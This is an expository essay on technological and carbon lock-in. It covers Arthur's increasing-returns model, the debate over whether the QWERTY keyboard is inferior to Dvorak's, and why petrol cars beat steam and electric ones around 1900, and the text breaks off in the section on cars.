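# Technological lock-in and the environment: how earlier choices limit later ones, from petrol cars to machine learning

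## What lock-in is and what produces it

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because people have built, learned and decided so much around it, even where a better or cleaner alternative exists. The idea comes from the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David, who in the 1980s separately tried to explain why markets sometimes settle on one product or standard and stay with it when circumstances change. Environmental researchers adopted the idea because fossil fuels seem to be a very large case of it. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies had locked themselves into coal, oil and gas. Carbon lock-in is now the usual term for lock-in to technologies, institutions and habits that emit carbon dioxide. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, call the world's energy system the largest network of infrastructure ever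 built and estimate that fossil fuels supplied roughly 80% of the energy it delivered.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent when its later states depend on earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the present technology has become very costly or practically impossible for its users.

An example from Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows the difference between path dependence and lock-in. Cars arrive on an island at about the same time. No law tells drivers which side of the road to use, neither side is better, and the drivers have no preference. If 55 of the first 100 happen to keep left, the next driver has a slight reason to do the same, and something as small as a dog running into the road may tip the balance further. The process is path-dependent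 at this stage, but a run of drivers who keep right could still reverse it. Once 99 in 100 keep left, the choice is locked in, because no driver can sensibly switch alone and a small payment to individual drivers would achieve nothing. A government could still end the lock-in by moving everybody across on the same day, at some expense.

Writers often blur path dependence and lock-in. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates a broad meaning of path dependence, in which earlier events simply affect later ones, from a narrow one, in which each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He prefers the narrow meaning, which comes close to lock-in. The broad one is still useful, because history can matter without preventing change. An association that has signed up 40% of its potential members is in a very different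 position if it used to have 10% than if it used to have them all, yet nothing fixes its membership at 40%. Antonelli (1997), in *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization*, describes small events with long-lasting consequences that people can later modify, though only to a limited extent. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which people can hardly modify the consequences at all.

### Four sources of increasing returns

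In most accounts, a technology moves from the first condition to the second because of increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the more people use it, the more the next user gains by choosing it. Ordinary goods tend to have diminishing returns. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, which has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once power companies have used them, further hydropower costs more and oil keeps a share of the market. Under increasing returns there is no such limit, and a small lead can grow until one technology has nearly the whole market. Arthur traced the effect to four sources.

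The simplest cause of lock-in is the spreading of fixed costs. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) reports that the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later disk cost $3. The average cost per disk therefore falls from $53 at one million copies to $4 at fifty million. A rival with an equally good program but few customers cannot match the larger company's price.

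Learning by use is slower. Engineers find the faults in a design by watching it operate. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air. Users learn as well. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus planes only needs to update their skills for the next Airbus, but would have to train them afresh for another maker's plane.

A network effect is the gain that each user gets from others using the same or a compatible technology. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, gives existing subscribers one more person to call. The gain can also come indirectly, through what other firms supply. A widely used computer system attracts programmers, their programs attract more buyers, and the buyers attract more programmers.

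The last source is expectation. People choosing between rival systems try to pick the one that will still have spare parts, software and trained staff in ten years. If most of them expect system A to prevail, they buy it, and their purchases help it prevail. Pierson treats this as a relative of the network effect but rightly keeps it separate, because it can work before any network exists. Expectations also hold back suppliers, since a firm with a promising new design may decide not to build it for fear that the makers of the necessary parts, facing the same uncertainty, will not supply it.

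These effects are strongest early on. Unruh notes that further adoption brings diminishing returns as a market fills up. By then, one technology has usually won. A subsidy to a rival technology is therefore much more effective at the start than later. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a mathematical model to argue that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift an economy off a path once lock-in has occurred.

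### Sunk costs and switching costs

Two easily confused kinds of cost keep users with the technology they already have. A sunk cost is money the owner has already spent and cannot recover by stopping. A switching cost is the money, time, skill or risk involved in changing to another technology.

Sunk costs produce lock-in because it is rational to ignore money already spent when deciding whether to replace equipment. In an invented example, a power plant of an old design costs 2 cents per unit of electricity to build and 4 cents to run, while a new design costs 2 cents to build and 3 cents to run. An investor starting from nothing compares 6 cents with 5 and builds the new design. The owner of an existing old plant has already spent the 2 cents, so they compare 4 cents with 5 and keep the old plant. The effect is largest for equipment that is expensive to build and cheap to run, which is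 how *Assessing carbon lock-in* describes the energy technologies most prone to lock-in.

Switching costs include retraining, new connections and the disruption of changing over, and they tend to rise the longer a technology has been in use. Some of these costs don't fall on any particular user. Puffert, an economic historian who has studied the width of railway track, points out that a railway that converts to a new gauge pays to rebuild its own lines, but its trains can then no longer run on neighbouring railways' track unless those railways convert too. Coordinating the conversions also costs money. Arthur suggests that in high-technology markets a new product often has to be two or three times better than an entrenched one in price, speed or convenience to displace it, though this figure is a rule of thumb and not a measurement.

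### Three types of carbon lock-in

Seto and colleagues extend this argument beyond buyers and sellers to governments and habits by distinguishing three types of carbon lock-in.

Infrastructural lock-in comes from long-lived physical things. Power plants last for decades, and street layouts can last for centuries. If a city's founders spread it thinly over a wide area, its inhabitants have to make long journeys whatever vehicles they use.

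Institutional lock-in comes from laws, agencies and political arrangements, and unlike the other types, it is largely deliberate. Companies that profit from the existing energy system press for rules that favour it, then use the money they gain from those rules to buy more influence. For example, Unruh cites an estimate that governments were still paying $200 billion a year in fossil fuel subsidies in the late 1990s, when the case against them was already well known.

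Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. A commuter who drives to work every morning soon does so without deciding to. In one experiment described in the review, researchers gave drivers a free bus pass for a month. A month after the pass expired, the drivers were still taking the bus more often than before and had a higher opinion of it, which suggests that they had never really weighed the alternative. But habits are hard to change. Of 77 studies of attempts to change how people travel, fewer than a fifth were methodologically strong, and only half of those found that people drove less.

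Seto and colleagues go further and claim that the three types reinforce one another, so that a move out of lock-in in one sphere provokes resistance in the others. In offices, for example, people are comfortable across a fairly wide range of temperatures, but electronic equipment needs a narrower range. Its requirements encouraged the practice of keeping buildings close to 22°C all year round, which in turn requires heavy heating and cooling machinery. The claim is plausible, but it rests on cases and not on any measurement of how strongly one type affects another, and Seto and colleagues concede that there is very little evidence on how long behavioural lock-in lasts. Their own account of German renewable energy also fits the claim awkwardly, because change in one sphere spread to the others instead of provoking resistance. A law that rewarded investment in renewables enlarged the industry,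 and the larger industry lobbied for the law.

### The techno-institutional complex

Unruh, who also co-wrote the 2016 review, had earlier coined the term "techno-institutional complex" for a technology together with the firms, laws, professions and habits that have grown up with it. His main example is electricity in the United States. When regulators approve a new power plant, the system grows and the cost of each unit of electricity falls. Cheaper and more reliable power attracts customers, and inventors devise new appliances, so demand rises. The regulators, whose job is to see that supply meets demand, then approve another plant, and the cycle starts again.

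This loop can operate even when everyone in it is sensible and honest. A regulator risks a blackout and their career by backing an unfamiliar technology, but very little by approving another conventional plant. Universities teach the engineering that employers ask for, and students choose courses that lead to known jobs. Banks prefer to lend to companies with collateral and a record of repayment, which are mostly the established ones. The concept adds to increasing returns the idea that a technology partly creates the demand, expertise and regulation that economists often treat as external.

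Unruh's idea explains persistence almost too easily. If every part of a system supports every other part, any technology that survives will seem to confirm it. Unruh offers no formal model and admits that his diagrams of the loops are rudimentary, so case studies have to show which link mattered. He describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent, since lighting went from whale oil to gas to electricity, each time against an established industry. In a sequel on escaping carbon lock-in, Unruh (2002) argues that the push may have to come from outside the complex of technologies and institutions.

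Countries can respond to the same outside shock in different ways. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France invested heavily in nuclear power, whose share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain faced the same shock, but its nuclear share rose from 12% to 19% over the same period.

### Who gains from lock-in

The French case also shows that lock-in is neutral. Nuclear power emits very little carbon dioxide, and its position in France appears to have survived the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as well as protests at home, for much the same reasons that coal survives elsewhere. A clean technology can even shut out a cleaner or cheaper one. In 2016 Seto and colleagues gave the example of perovskite, a promising solar cell material that was receiving little US federal research money compared with silicon, which nearly all panels then on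 sale used.

Whether a given lock-in is bad depends on whose interests one counts. A pipeline is useless for anything but its present purpose, so its owner benefits from continued demand for oil. Households benefit too, from cheap and reliable energy. The emissions harm other people, many of them far away or not yet born, who had no part in the decision.

### What lock-in is not

A technology may also last simply because it is cheaper. A newcomer with no equipment, training or contracts to protect would still choose power from a hydroelectric dam on an excellent site, so lock-in is not needed to explain the dam's continued use. But a low price may itself result from long use, through scale and learning. To tell the difference, one has to know whether a rival produced in the same volume would still cost more, and often nobody does. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose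 critique Puffert summarises, argue further that where switching would cost more than it gained, the apparently inferior technology is the efficient choice once all costs are counted. That may well be true, but users may still be stuck with that technology. The conclusion also depends on which costs are counted, and the initial choice of infrastructure usually reflects private costs and leaves out pollution.

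Slow replacement of old equipment also differs from lock-in. A factory that keeps a serviceable boiler for another ten years is responding to a sunk cost, and the delay ends when the boiler wears out. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence and contrasts it with the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, and engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, yet over half the world's railway routes have Stephenson's. It persists because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains. A good test for distinguishing lock-in from slow replacement is therefore what the owner buys when the old machine fails.

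The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. If a new car burns half as much fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 20% further, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%, so a fifth of the expected saving is lost. Rising consumption is not by itself evidence of lock-in, because rebound can happen with a technology that its users could abandon tomorrow without loss. Rebound and lock-in often occur together, though, since extra use may justify extra roads or power plants that are then hard to give up.

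### Four questions for any case

Telling these things apart requires looking at a technology's history, and the same four questions apply to a refrigerant gas and a large machine-learning model.

1. What was chosen early, by whom, and what else was available at the time?
2. What made it pay to stay? The answer may be any of the four sources of increasing returns, or only a sunk cost that time will remove.
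3. Who defended it, and did they have the means to shape the rules?
4. What would leaving cost, and would the people who had to pay be the ones who gained?

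## The typewriter keyboard and the model of increasing returns

Increasing returns explain why a leading technology tends to stay ahead, but not which technology takes the lead or how large the lead must be before it is secure. Arthur's model answers both questions under simple assumptions. Arthur circulated it as a working paper in 1983, and the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. Arthur recalls that four leading journals rejected it during those six years. The article now has more than 13,000 citations. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits it with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Economists have argued about whether the model describes any real case, mostly over the typewriter keyboard.

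### Two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters choose one at a time, each when their old machine fails, so they cannot wait for something better, and they keep what they choose. Half of them, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. An adopter's payoff is a fixed amount, which reflects their preference, plus a gain for each earlier adopter of the same technology.

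| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the gains per earlier adopter. R adopters prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, while S adopters prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S.

An S adopter abandons B when A's payoff, a_S + s × n_A, exceeds B's, b_S + s × n_B. This happens when A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. Similarly, an R adopter abandons A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. In both cases the critical lead is the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adopter.

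While neither technology has reached its critical lead, all adopters follow their own preferences. Each R arrival raises A's lead by one and each S arrival lowers it by one. Because the order of arrival is random, the lead follows a random walk, like the running score in a coin-tossing game. Once a technology passes its critical lead, both types choose it, so its lead grows with every arrival. The critical leads are therefore barriers at which the random walk stops. The walk is certain to reach one of them eventually, and from then on one technology gets every new adopter.

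Arthur uses "random" to mean only that an observer who knows everybody's preferences does not know the order in which they will arrive. Early luck has a lasting effect on market shares only when returns increase. If earlier adoptions make no difference to payoffs, the typical lead after 10,000 adoptions is only about 100, which leaves the market split roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. If returns diminish, adopters avoid the more crowded technology, the barriers push the lead back instead of stopping it, and the market again divides about equally.

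### An example with barriers at 20

Suppose that, before anyone has adopted, each person values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. The preference is worth 2, and 2 divided by 0.1 puts the barriers at a lead of 20 either way. (At exactly 20 the two payoffs are equal, and the calculations below assume that people then join the majority.)

From any lead between the barriers, the next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower it, so A's chance of winning at a lead of 5 is the average of its chances at 4 and 6. Because this holds at every point between the barriers, the chance rises in a straight line from 0 where B leads by 20 to 1 where A leads by 20. At a lead of d, it is (d + 20)/40. Each technology wins half the time from a tie, while a lead of 5 raises A's chance to 62.5% and a lead of 15 raises it to 87.5%. Similar reasoning shows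 that the contest lasts an average of 400 − d² more adoptions, or 400 from a tie. It can therefore stay open for a long time, and a small early lead helps but is far from decisive.

The strength of adopters' preferences still affects the outcome. If R adopters valued A's advantage at 4 instead of 2, B would need a lead of 40 to win them over, and A would win two-thirds of the time from a tie. The mix of adopters matters even more. The appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the calculation to cases where one type of adopter is more common. With barriers at 20, A wins 69% of the time if 51% of arrivals prefer it, and 98% of the time if 55% do. The outcome therefore depends on luck only when the two technologies start out almost equally popular.

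The example also shows why subsidies become less effective as a technology's lead grows. Once A has passed its barrier, an S adopter who chooses B gives up 0.1 times A's lead, minus the 2 that their preference for B is worth. To persuade that person to choose B, a government must pay about 1 at a lead of 30 and about 8 at a lead of 100. Paying only S adopters stops the lead from growing on average but does not shrink it, because R adopters still choose A. To shrink a lead of 100, the government would also have to pay R adopters about 12 each. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the other technology, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep both, as with road and rail freight.

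### How the worse technology can win

Neither technology in that example is better overall, since half the adopters prefer each. Arthur used a second example, in which all adopters have the same preferences, to show that a market can settle on the worse technology. The first adopter of A gets a return of 10, and the return rises by 0.1 with each adoption of A. The return on B starts at 4 but rises by 0.3 with each adoption of B.

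| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and B is never adopted. If everyone had chosen B, the first thirty adopters would have done worse than they did with A, but almost everyone after them would have done better. B's total payoff would have equalled A's at the sixty-first adoption and reached 1,885 by the hundredth, compared with 1,495 for A. This result doesn't depend on luck. Each adopter makes the sensible choice, but nobody has a reason to accept a lower payoff during B's early development for the benefit of later users.

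In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that somebody usually would have such a reason. If a company owned B, it could pay the first adopter 6 to choose it, the next 5.7, and so on until B could compete unaided after twenty adoptions. With the figures above, this would cost about 63, which the company could recover from later users. If A also had an owner who made competing payments, B's owner could still afford to spend more, since B creates more value. Landowners do something similar when they offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district.

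Their real example is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. The rival VHS format had longer tapes, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Betamax's head start did not protect it against a format that buyers preferred and that large companies were ready to promote. Puffert accepts that Betamax was not the better system, but cites research showing that manufacturers and shops also backed VHS because they saw others backing it, so planning by companies and increasing returns can operate together.

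The objection is strongest for a patented product whose owner can foresee how good it will become. It is much weaker where nobody owns the technology or where, as Puffert stresses, nobody knows the payoffs in advance. People choosing between technologies lack figures like the 0.3 in the table. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already written, in a foreword to Arthur's collected papers, that the model applied to cases of limited information.

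### David's account of QWERTY

The layout of typewriter keys seemed to be a real case of a worse technology winning. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who first arranged his keys alphabetically. His machine printed on the underside of the paper carriage, out of the typist's sight. When two typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, jammed, every further keystroke printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY after its first six letters.

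The machine cost $125 and sold poorly, and at the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 in the United States. Rivals soon built typewriters without typebars. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

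David's explanation is touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers had adapted to Remington's layout from the start. A typist's skill and a machine are of little use unless they match, so offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while building a machine with different keys was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Most employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another office.

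David also claimed that QWERTY was the wrong layout. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had designed a rival keyboard in the 1930s. David repeated a report that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard was recovered within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

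### The evidence for the Dvorak keyboard

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence for QWERTY's inferiority. They described the main experiments again in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine *Reason*. They traced a copy of the Navy study to a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in a Vermont farmhouse, after failing to find one in the Library of Congress, the National Archives or the Navy's own library.

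In the study, 14 Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at an average of 29 words a minute, improved by 28% with further training on QWERTY. But the report does not explain how either group was chosen. The Dvorak typists had roughly average intelligence scores and above-average dexterity, so their slow start suggests they had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. No such scores exist for the QWERTY group.

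The experimenters also measured the groups differently. For Dvorak they compared the first test with the last. For QWERTY they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the finishing speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. But the QWERTY group's reported gain was about 8 words a minute, and even twice that is less than the Dvorak group's 24, so this would not explain the whole difference. The doubt about whether the groups were comparable is more serious, and so is Dvorak's role. He held the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and, by a later researcher's account, ran the experiment himself.

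That later researcher, Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University, carried out a more careful test for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Two small studies in the 1970s found a similar delay. After 104 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before, and after 100 hours, typists at Oregon State University had reached at most 97.6% of their old speed. Neither study trained a QWERTY group for comparison.

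Strong's groups were small, but his result is much more credible than the Navy's. However, it addresses a narrower question than the one David raised, because experienced QWERTY typists carry old habits to a new keyboard. A layout could be a poor choice for them and still a good one for beginners. Estimates on that question differ less than the dispute suggests. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited gave Dvorak an advantage of at most two to six percent, and the ergonomist Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, put it at about ten percent.

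Even if real, an advantage of that size may not be worth the retraining. If retraining takes 100 hours, a person who types for two hours a day and saves a tenth of that time needs 500 working days to make up those hours. If the saving is two percent, they need 2,500. Computer users can reassign the keys in software, so they do not need a new machine, but they still have to retrain. Puffert concludes that the claim of a dramatic loss has failed, but that a modest loss due to history may remain.

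### Whether QWERTY won by accident

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the history. Popular accounts gave great weight to an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, in which Frank McGurrin, a touch typist using a Remington, easily beat a man who hunted for each key on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. But typing contests were common, and Caligraph typists won some too. In Brooklyn in 1889, one of them typed 142 words a minute over five minutes, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. These results show that touch typing was possible on other keyboards, but not how many people could learn it on them. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they offered no evidence that makers did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

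More recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argued in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the QWERTY layout was efficient at preventing jams. Early typebars hung in a circular basket, where neighbouring bars jammed most easily. With 26 letters and about 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours, and QWERTY mostly paired letters that seldom occur together in English. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would have made adjacent bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay found that foreign versions such as the French AZERTY were also highly efficient.

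The counts are good evidence that Sholes solved his problem well. Galbraith and Kay also claim that he and his partner James Densmore kept the principle behind the layout as a trade secret. Their evidence is largely that the two men's letters rarely mention keyboard design, which could have more ordinary explanations. In November 1872 Densmore typed a letter to his stepson on a rearranged keyboard. He complained of having to unlearn the old one, but reported that he was getting used to the new one by the end of the letter. Strong's typists, by contrast, were already skilled on the layout they had learned and needed over 100 hours to retrain.

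A design can become locked in even if there was originally a good reason for it. From about 1900, makers gave up the old basket for machines with visible print, but the layout remained after the problem it solved was gone. Galbraith and Kay attribute its later survival to causes other than path dependence, but the sequence fits what Arthur in 1983 called the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, the users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it. He had listed QWERTY as an example and explained the jamming. His coin-tossing model, in which neither technology has an initial advantage, therefore describes his own best-known case poorly.

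### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the disagreement was about what David had to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis tried to settle this by dividing path dependence into three degrees.

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A person who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it. People may regret the result, yet they did as well as their knowledge allowed.
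- In third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have known of a better course, could have taken it at a cost smaller than the benefit, and did not.

Only the last kind of error is a market failure in their sense. Harmless persistence wastes nothing, and no market or government can act on knowledge that does not exist. The cost of a remedy includes the work of organising it, such as persuading every typist to change.

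Most claims about QWERTY meet the weaker tests but not the strongest. A layout from 1873 still affects people today. If Norman is right, it also leaves them somewhat worse off than they would be with a layout that nobody had designed by then. The Navy's figures, by contrast, implied a huge, avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that an investment recovered in ten days would repay itself at least 23 times in a year, and asked why no large employer had noticed. David's point that typists can leave with their skills might explain why employers pass up an investment that takes two years to recover, but it hardly explains why they would pass up one that takes ten days.

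Liebowitz and Margolis inferred from the lack of proven cases that avoidable errors are rare. They argued that anyone who knows of a better path and stands to gain from it will pay to bring it about, or will invent a contract or a business that does. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail since they would correct any failure. He added that what is profitable for one firm in its present situation may not benefit everyone together. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that markets reach the best result. That is a fair question, but it does not establish how many serious failures there are or make the Navy study more credible.

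The best candidate for an avoidable error is the British railways' use of very small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger wagons and matching equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulations obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons were replaced when the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers needed these. Scott did not calculate what it would have cost to change the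 rules earlier, so it remains uncertain whether the error was avoidable.

### What unpriced pollution changes

The argument that those who gain from a better path will pay for it holds only if they can. A bad keyboard mostly harms the people who use it, whereas pollution largely harms people other than those who use the polluting technology.

Suppose in the model that each adoption of A or B adds 0.1 to that technology's payoff, that A starts at 10 and B at 9, and that every adoption of A does damage worth 3 to outsiders. At equal numbers of adopters, B is better by 2 once the damage is counted, but every buyer prefers A. Ownership of the technologies does not correct this mistake and may reinforce it. A's owner can outbid B's because A is worth more to paying customers, and the outsiders who bear the damage have no say in the sale.

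A tax of 3 on each adoption of A would lead everyone to choose B if the government imposed it at the start, but it would change nobody's choice once A had more than 20 adopters. By then, starting again with B would also cost more than it saved, even counting the damage from A, because people would lose the benefits of A's earlier use. If the damage were 15, a tax of that size could still move new adopters to B until A had 140 users. Delay can therefore mean that an error a small tax would have prevented is no longer worth correcting.

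Where pollution is involved, the degree of path dependence therefore depends heavily on when people learned of the damage. If nobody knew of it while A was spreading, the outcome is regrettable but not a market failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. If people did know, and a workable tax would have cost less than it saved, the outcome is an avoidable error, because their definition counts benefits to society as a whole, not just to buyers. Their definition can cover pollution, but their main reason for expecting such errors to be rare does not apply to it.

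They could still answer that a government remedy has to be feasible as well as desirable. Unruh argues that carbon lock-in produces persistent failures of policy as well as of markets, which makes that condition hard to apply. If the makers of a polluting technology can block a tax, one may treat their opposition as a limit on what is feasible, in which case the error was unavoidable, or as part of the failure itself, but the damage is the same either way.

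## Cars: the petrol engine and the driverless car

Almost none of the people who chose between the first cars knew that burning petrol might warm the planet. As far as the climate is concerned, their choice was therefore not an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, however harmful it has turned out to be. Petrol had two serious rivals around 1900, steam and electricity. Economic historians disagree about whether petrol won by luck, because it was better, or because few places had the electricity that electric cars needed.

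### Steam, electricity and petrol

In 1900 American factories made fewer petrol cars than steam or electric ones. Foreman-Peck, in *‘Technological Lock-in’ and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, gives these figures from the US census:

| Power source | Cars made in the US, 1900 | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1,681 | $682 |
| Electricity | 1,575 | $1,822 |
| Petrol | 936 | $938 |

Four years later, American makers produced 21,692 cars, and all but 300 of them had petrol engines.

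Some historians have put this reversal down to chance. But American makers had largely abandoned steam ten years before the 1914 outbreak of cattle disease that, in one well-known story, closed the public horse troughs where drivers of steam cars refilled with water. Steam also lost the market despite an early lead, when factories made more Locomobiles, a light steam car, than any petrol car of the time. Economies of scale cannot have decided the contest, because Ford began large-batch production of the Model T only in 1908.

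Foreman-Peck attributes the outcome largely to fuel costs. The successful steam cars burned petrol too, but they used it to boil water, which wasted much of the heat. In an American trial in 1902, they averaged 8.4 miles per gallon, against 16.1 for petrol cars, and most also needed about a gallon of water per mile. Steam cars were cheaper to build, partly because they had no gearbox. A cheaper car that used more fuel made sense in the United States, where petrol cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon, but less so in Europe, where it cost perhaps twice as much.

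The figures support this only in part. At 12 cents a gallon, a petrol car had to travel about 37,000 miles before its lower fuel bill made up for its higher price. At 24 cents, the distance fell to under 19,000 miles. That fits the early European preference for petrol, but 37,000 miles was a very long way for a car in 1902, so fuel costs alone can hardly explain why Americans gave up steam so quickly. The petrol engine was also improving fast. The average speed of finishers in French road races rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in March 1900.

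Foreman-Peck also argues that petrol won in the United States, Britain, France and Germany despite their different laws, roads and fuel prices. If steam had had an even chance in each country, the probability of its losing in all four would have been one in sixteen. But this calculation assumes the four contests were independent, and they were not. Foreman-Peck himself describes American engineers copying European petrol cars, and in 1905 Henry Ford studied a part from a crashed French car to learn why its steel was so strong and light. Better evidence against chance is that petrol was already the usual choice in Europe before mass production could favour it. Of the 322 French firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904, 292 chose petrol.

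### Range or electricity supply

Electric cars lost for different reasons. In the late 1890s they had to be recharged every 16 miles and climbed hills badly. Vibration damaged their heavy batteries, which needed replacing at least every other year. By British estimates for 1900, an electric two-seater cost nearly twice as much to run as a small petrol car. Electric cars sold best in flat cities such as Chicago and kept a market in New York until about the First World War.

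Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, dispute that electric cars lost to petrol cars because they were the worse product. They used data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 to estimate why makers chose one power source over another. In *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, an article for Scientific American, they report that electric cars of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge and were not overpriced for their performance. The difficulty was finding electricity. Private utilities saw little profit in supplying homes, and in the early 1930s most American households still had a poor supply or none, so makers of electric cars could sell only in cities.

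Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated an America in which electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that this would have given electric cars the advantage. In *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, Bakker (2021) gives electric cars a possible market share of 68–79% if the grid had spread 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible result is a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. They estimate that carbon dioxide emissions per mile would have been up to 75% lower in 1940.

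The two accounts describe different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Electric cars could have had a range of 16 miles in the late 1890s and 90 miles in the 1910s, and makers settled on petrol in between. Some of Foreman-Peck's own figures also support the argument about electricity supply. In 1905 London used a fifth as much electric power per head as Berlin. Of the German firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904, 13% chose electricity, compared with 6% of British firms, although the German share was only 12 companies.

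The simulation is harder to trust. It assumes that the link between grids and makers' choices would have held in a country with far more electricity than it really had. It also requires a national grid to have appeared earlier, which is a far bigger change than the small accidents in Arthur's model, since Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York only in 1882. Makers most likely chose petrol because it suited the conditions of the time. Drivers could carry it in a can to places with no supply network, which they couldn't do with electricity.

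### What grew up around the petrol engine

American homes eventually got electricity, but car makers did not reconsider their choice, because other industries had by then adapted to petrol. Most earlier work on lock-in had looked for feedback within a single industry. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) used the history of the car to draw attention to feedback between industries.

The first motorists bought petrol in cans from general stores and chemists. As their numbers grew, oil companies built filling stations, which made petrol cars more useful on long journeys and so helped sell more of them. Blacksmiths and bicycle repairers learned to mend engines, so a buyer in a small town could count on finding a mechanic for a petrol car but not for an electric one.

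Public money soon went into the same system. American roads outside the cities were very poor in 1900. From 1916 the federal government gave money to states that had a highway department, so each state acquired an office to build roads. In 1919 Oregon began to tax petrol to pay for roads, and within about ten years every other state had done the same. More driving brought in more tax, the tax paid for more roads, and better roads encouraged more driving. This loop closely resembles the one Unruh described for American electricity, with highway departments in place of the regulators who approved power plants.

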